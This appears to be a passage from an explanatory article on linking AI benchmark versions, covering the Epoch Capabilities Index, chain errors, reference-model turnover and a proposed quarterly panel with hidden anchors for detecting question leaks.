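An error in measuring a fixed model therefore affects the whole scale. Suppose inflated benchmark scores had made GPT-5 look two points stronger than it was. The measured distance between the two fixed models would be 22 points instead of 20, and Epoch AI's software would shrink the whole scale to bring that distance back to 20. A model that belonged at 174 would appear at 130 + 44 × 20/22 = 170.

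The index also includes FrontierMath, whose questions changed. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers and later issued a second version. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the two versions as separate benchmarks and corrects the old scores for the faulty problems, so a raw score of 40% counts as 40/57, or 70%. If a model has taken both versions, only its newer score counts. This avoids counting the same skill twice, but it also means that the index can compare the two versions only through models' scores on other benchmarks.

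### How well the index works

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon ($R^2$ = 0.85). GPQA-Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

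That is a good result, but newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so any two measures of progress will agree to some extent. METR's time horizons are also now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so they can no longer be used to check it independently.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks. Linking doesn't remove that inflation, because the calculation treats a high score the same way whether it reflects skill or recognition. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, which stops developers from reporting only their best results, but a provider could still recognise those benchmarks.

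The choice of statistical method also matters. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a switch to a method that gives better-justified margins of error. Tim H (2026) soon objected, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, to how it handles perfect scores. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. Counting it as 99% instead would lower the log-odds by 2.3, which amounts to 11 index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. Other benchmarks would offset much of this in the final index, but a perfect score still shows only that the test was too easy for the model.

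Epoch AI also recalculates the whole scale when new results come in, so a model's index score can change even if nobody has tested the model again. Anyone who quotes a score should give its date.

### How quickly reference models fall behind

An evaluator can use the index to estimate roughly how long a frozen reference model stays useful. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024. If the evaluator makes its panel harder at the same rate, a reference model that starts at 80% will fall to 20% in about 11 months on a panel as steep as ARC-AGI, or in about two and a half years on one as steep as WeirdML.

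After that, the frozen model becomes a poor anchor. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5. On a panel hard enough that Fable 5.2 gets half the questions right, a frozen model at GPT-5's level would score about 13% if the panel had WeirdML's slope and 0.6% if it had ARC-AGI's. On 200 questions, 0.6% is about one right answer. Getting one more right by luck would make the panel look 0.7 units easier.

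*EsoLang-Bench* is an extreme example of this problem. All five models that Sharma and Chopra tested scored zero in the programming language Whitespace with every prompting method. Rerunning those models on new Whitespace problems would show whether the problems had become much easier, but not whether they had become harder, because scores cannot fall below zero.

Evaluators therefore need to add newer reference models before the old ones become useless. A reasonable rule is to keep each reference model while it scores between 20% and 80%, and to run both the old and new ones on at least two versions of the test.

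A closed reference model could stay closer to the frontier, but its provider would receive every question and could withdraw the model or change it without notice. Both models that fix Epoch AI's scale are closed. If a provider withdraws one, nobody can run it on new benchmarks, so its position depends entirely on old results. The index can still work because many other models connect the old benchmarks with the new ones, but a small panel with one closed reference model would lose its only link.

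Two scales can't be compared without enough overlap, even if they use the same formula. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, says that Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a mixture of internal and public benchmarks. Anthropic's numbers therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

### Errors along a chain

Two versions of a test that share no questions can be compared through the overlapping versions between them. LiveBench planned to replace a sixth of its questions each month, so the January and February versions would share most of their questions, but the January and July versions would share none. Comparing January with July would take six month-to-month comparisons, each with its own error.

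If each link has an independent standard error $s$, the error after $k$ links is

$$s\sqrt{k}$$

With $s$ = 0.11 and a new version every quarter, the standard error after three years is 0.11 × √12 ≈ 0.38 units, or about eight percentage points for a model near 70%. Leaks are worse because their errors all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. A leak that adds only 0.05 units per quarter adds 0.6 units over three years, enough to raise a score from 70% to 81%.

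A direct link between distant versions avoids most of this. If the same frozen models take the first version and the thirteenth, the evaluator can compare those two without the eleven in between. The evaluator can also use this comparison to check the chain. If the chain shows that the thirteenth version is 1.2 units harder than the first, but the direct comparison shows 0.4, the chain probably contains an error, most likely caused by a leak.

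Chain errors matter most to people who study the speed of AI progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in spring 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. This agrees with METR's finding that time horizons began to grow faster that year, but increasing leaks of benchmark questions would also look like faster progress. Even without leaks, the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, and Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

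### Models are not pupils

Linking methods come from tests of people, and language models break some of their assumptions, including that a single number can describe a test-taker's ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. If an evaluator replaced some of a panel's mathematics questions with programming questions, the two models could swap places without either changing. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images.

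This objection is serious for an index that combines chess, chemistry and web browsing, but much less so for a single panel that keeps the same mix of subjects and formats from version to version. An evaluator can reduce the problem further by linking each subject separately, although each link is then based on fewer questions.

Another assumption is that test-takers are independent. Many models learn from the same web pages, and some train on other models' answers, so results from 264 models provide less information than results from 264 unrelated pupils would. Margins of error calculated without accounting for this are probably too narrow.

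The index also uses average scores, whereas exam boards analyse answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in their calculation, although the questions and answers would be the same. They used averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a combined mathematics index built from individual questions in several benchmarks. An evaluator that runs its own panel has all the individual answers and can build an index the same way.

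### A quarterly panel

A science panel with a new version every quarter can combine the methods above. A small organisation could run a panel of this size, although writing 640 good questions a year would still be its largest expense.

| Part | Size | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 160 each quarter | Reference models, then all providers | Calculating the score |
| Hidden anchors | 80, drawn at random from last quarter's new questions | Reference models and all providers | Detecting leaks |
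| Sealed questions | 100, kept for years | Reference models only | Comparing old and new reference models |
| Reference models | Four open-weight models | Run on the evaluator's own machines | Measuring difficulty |

The evaluator never publishes any of these questions and retires each anchor after its second use. It runs the reference models on the new questions before any provider has seen them, so it can still replace some if the set is much too hard or too easy.

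Suppose the four reference models average 55% on the spring questions and 50% on the summer ones. Their log-odds of a correct answer fall from 0.20 to 0, so the summer version is harder by 0.20 log-odds. The standard error of that difference is about 0.11 if the four models make different mistakes, and up to 0.22 if they all make the same ones.

A commercial model then scores 70% in spring and 72% in summer. Its summer log-odds are 0.94, and adding 0.20 gives 1.14, which is 76% on the spring scale. Linking therefore raises the measured gain from two points to six. The linked gain has a standard error of about five points, so one quarter's results aren't enough to show that the model has improved. The evaluator should publish the raw score, the linked score and the margin of error together.

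Next the evaluator looks at the anchors. A model that scores 76% on the spring scale should get about 61 of the 80 right, but this one gets 72. The standard error, which allows for chance in both sets of answers and for error in the link, is about five questions, so the excess of 11 is a little over two standard errors. The reference models score the same on the anchors as they did in spring, which rules out a change in the evaluator's software. If the other commercial models show no excess either, the cause probably lies with this model or its provider.

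A panel that tests many models will sometimes produce an excess of this size by chance, so the evaluator shouldn't accuse anyone yet. It can repeat the check in autumn, when the anchors will be a different 80 questions. A second excess of the same size would bring the combined evidence to about three standard errors. Even then, the evaluator couldn't tell from the anchors whether the model had memorised the questions or the provider had recognised them.

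The model's published score stays at 76%, because neither the score nor the link depends on the commercial models' answers to the anchors. But if the provider recognises the style of the whole panel, it can raise the score on both the new questions and the anchors, and this check will not detect it.

After two years, the evaluator prepares to replace one of the reference models with a stronger one. Both models answer the current panel and the 100 sealed questions, which no provider has received. If the difference in ability between the models is the same on both sets, allowing for chance, the new model can replace the old one. Otherwise, the evaluator keeps the old model for another quarter and looks for the reason.
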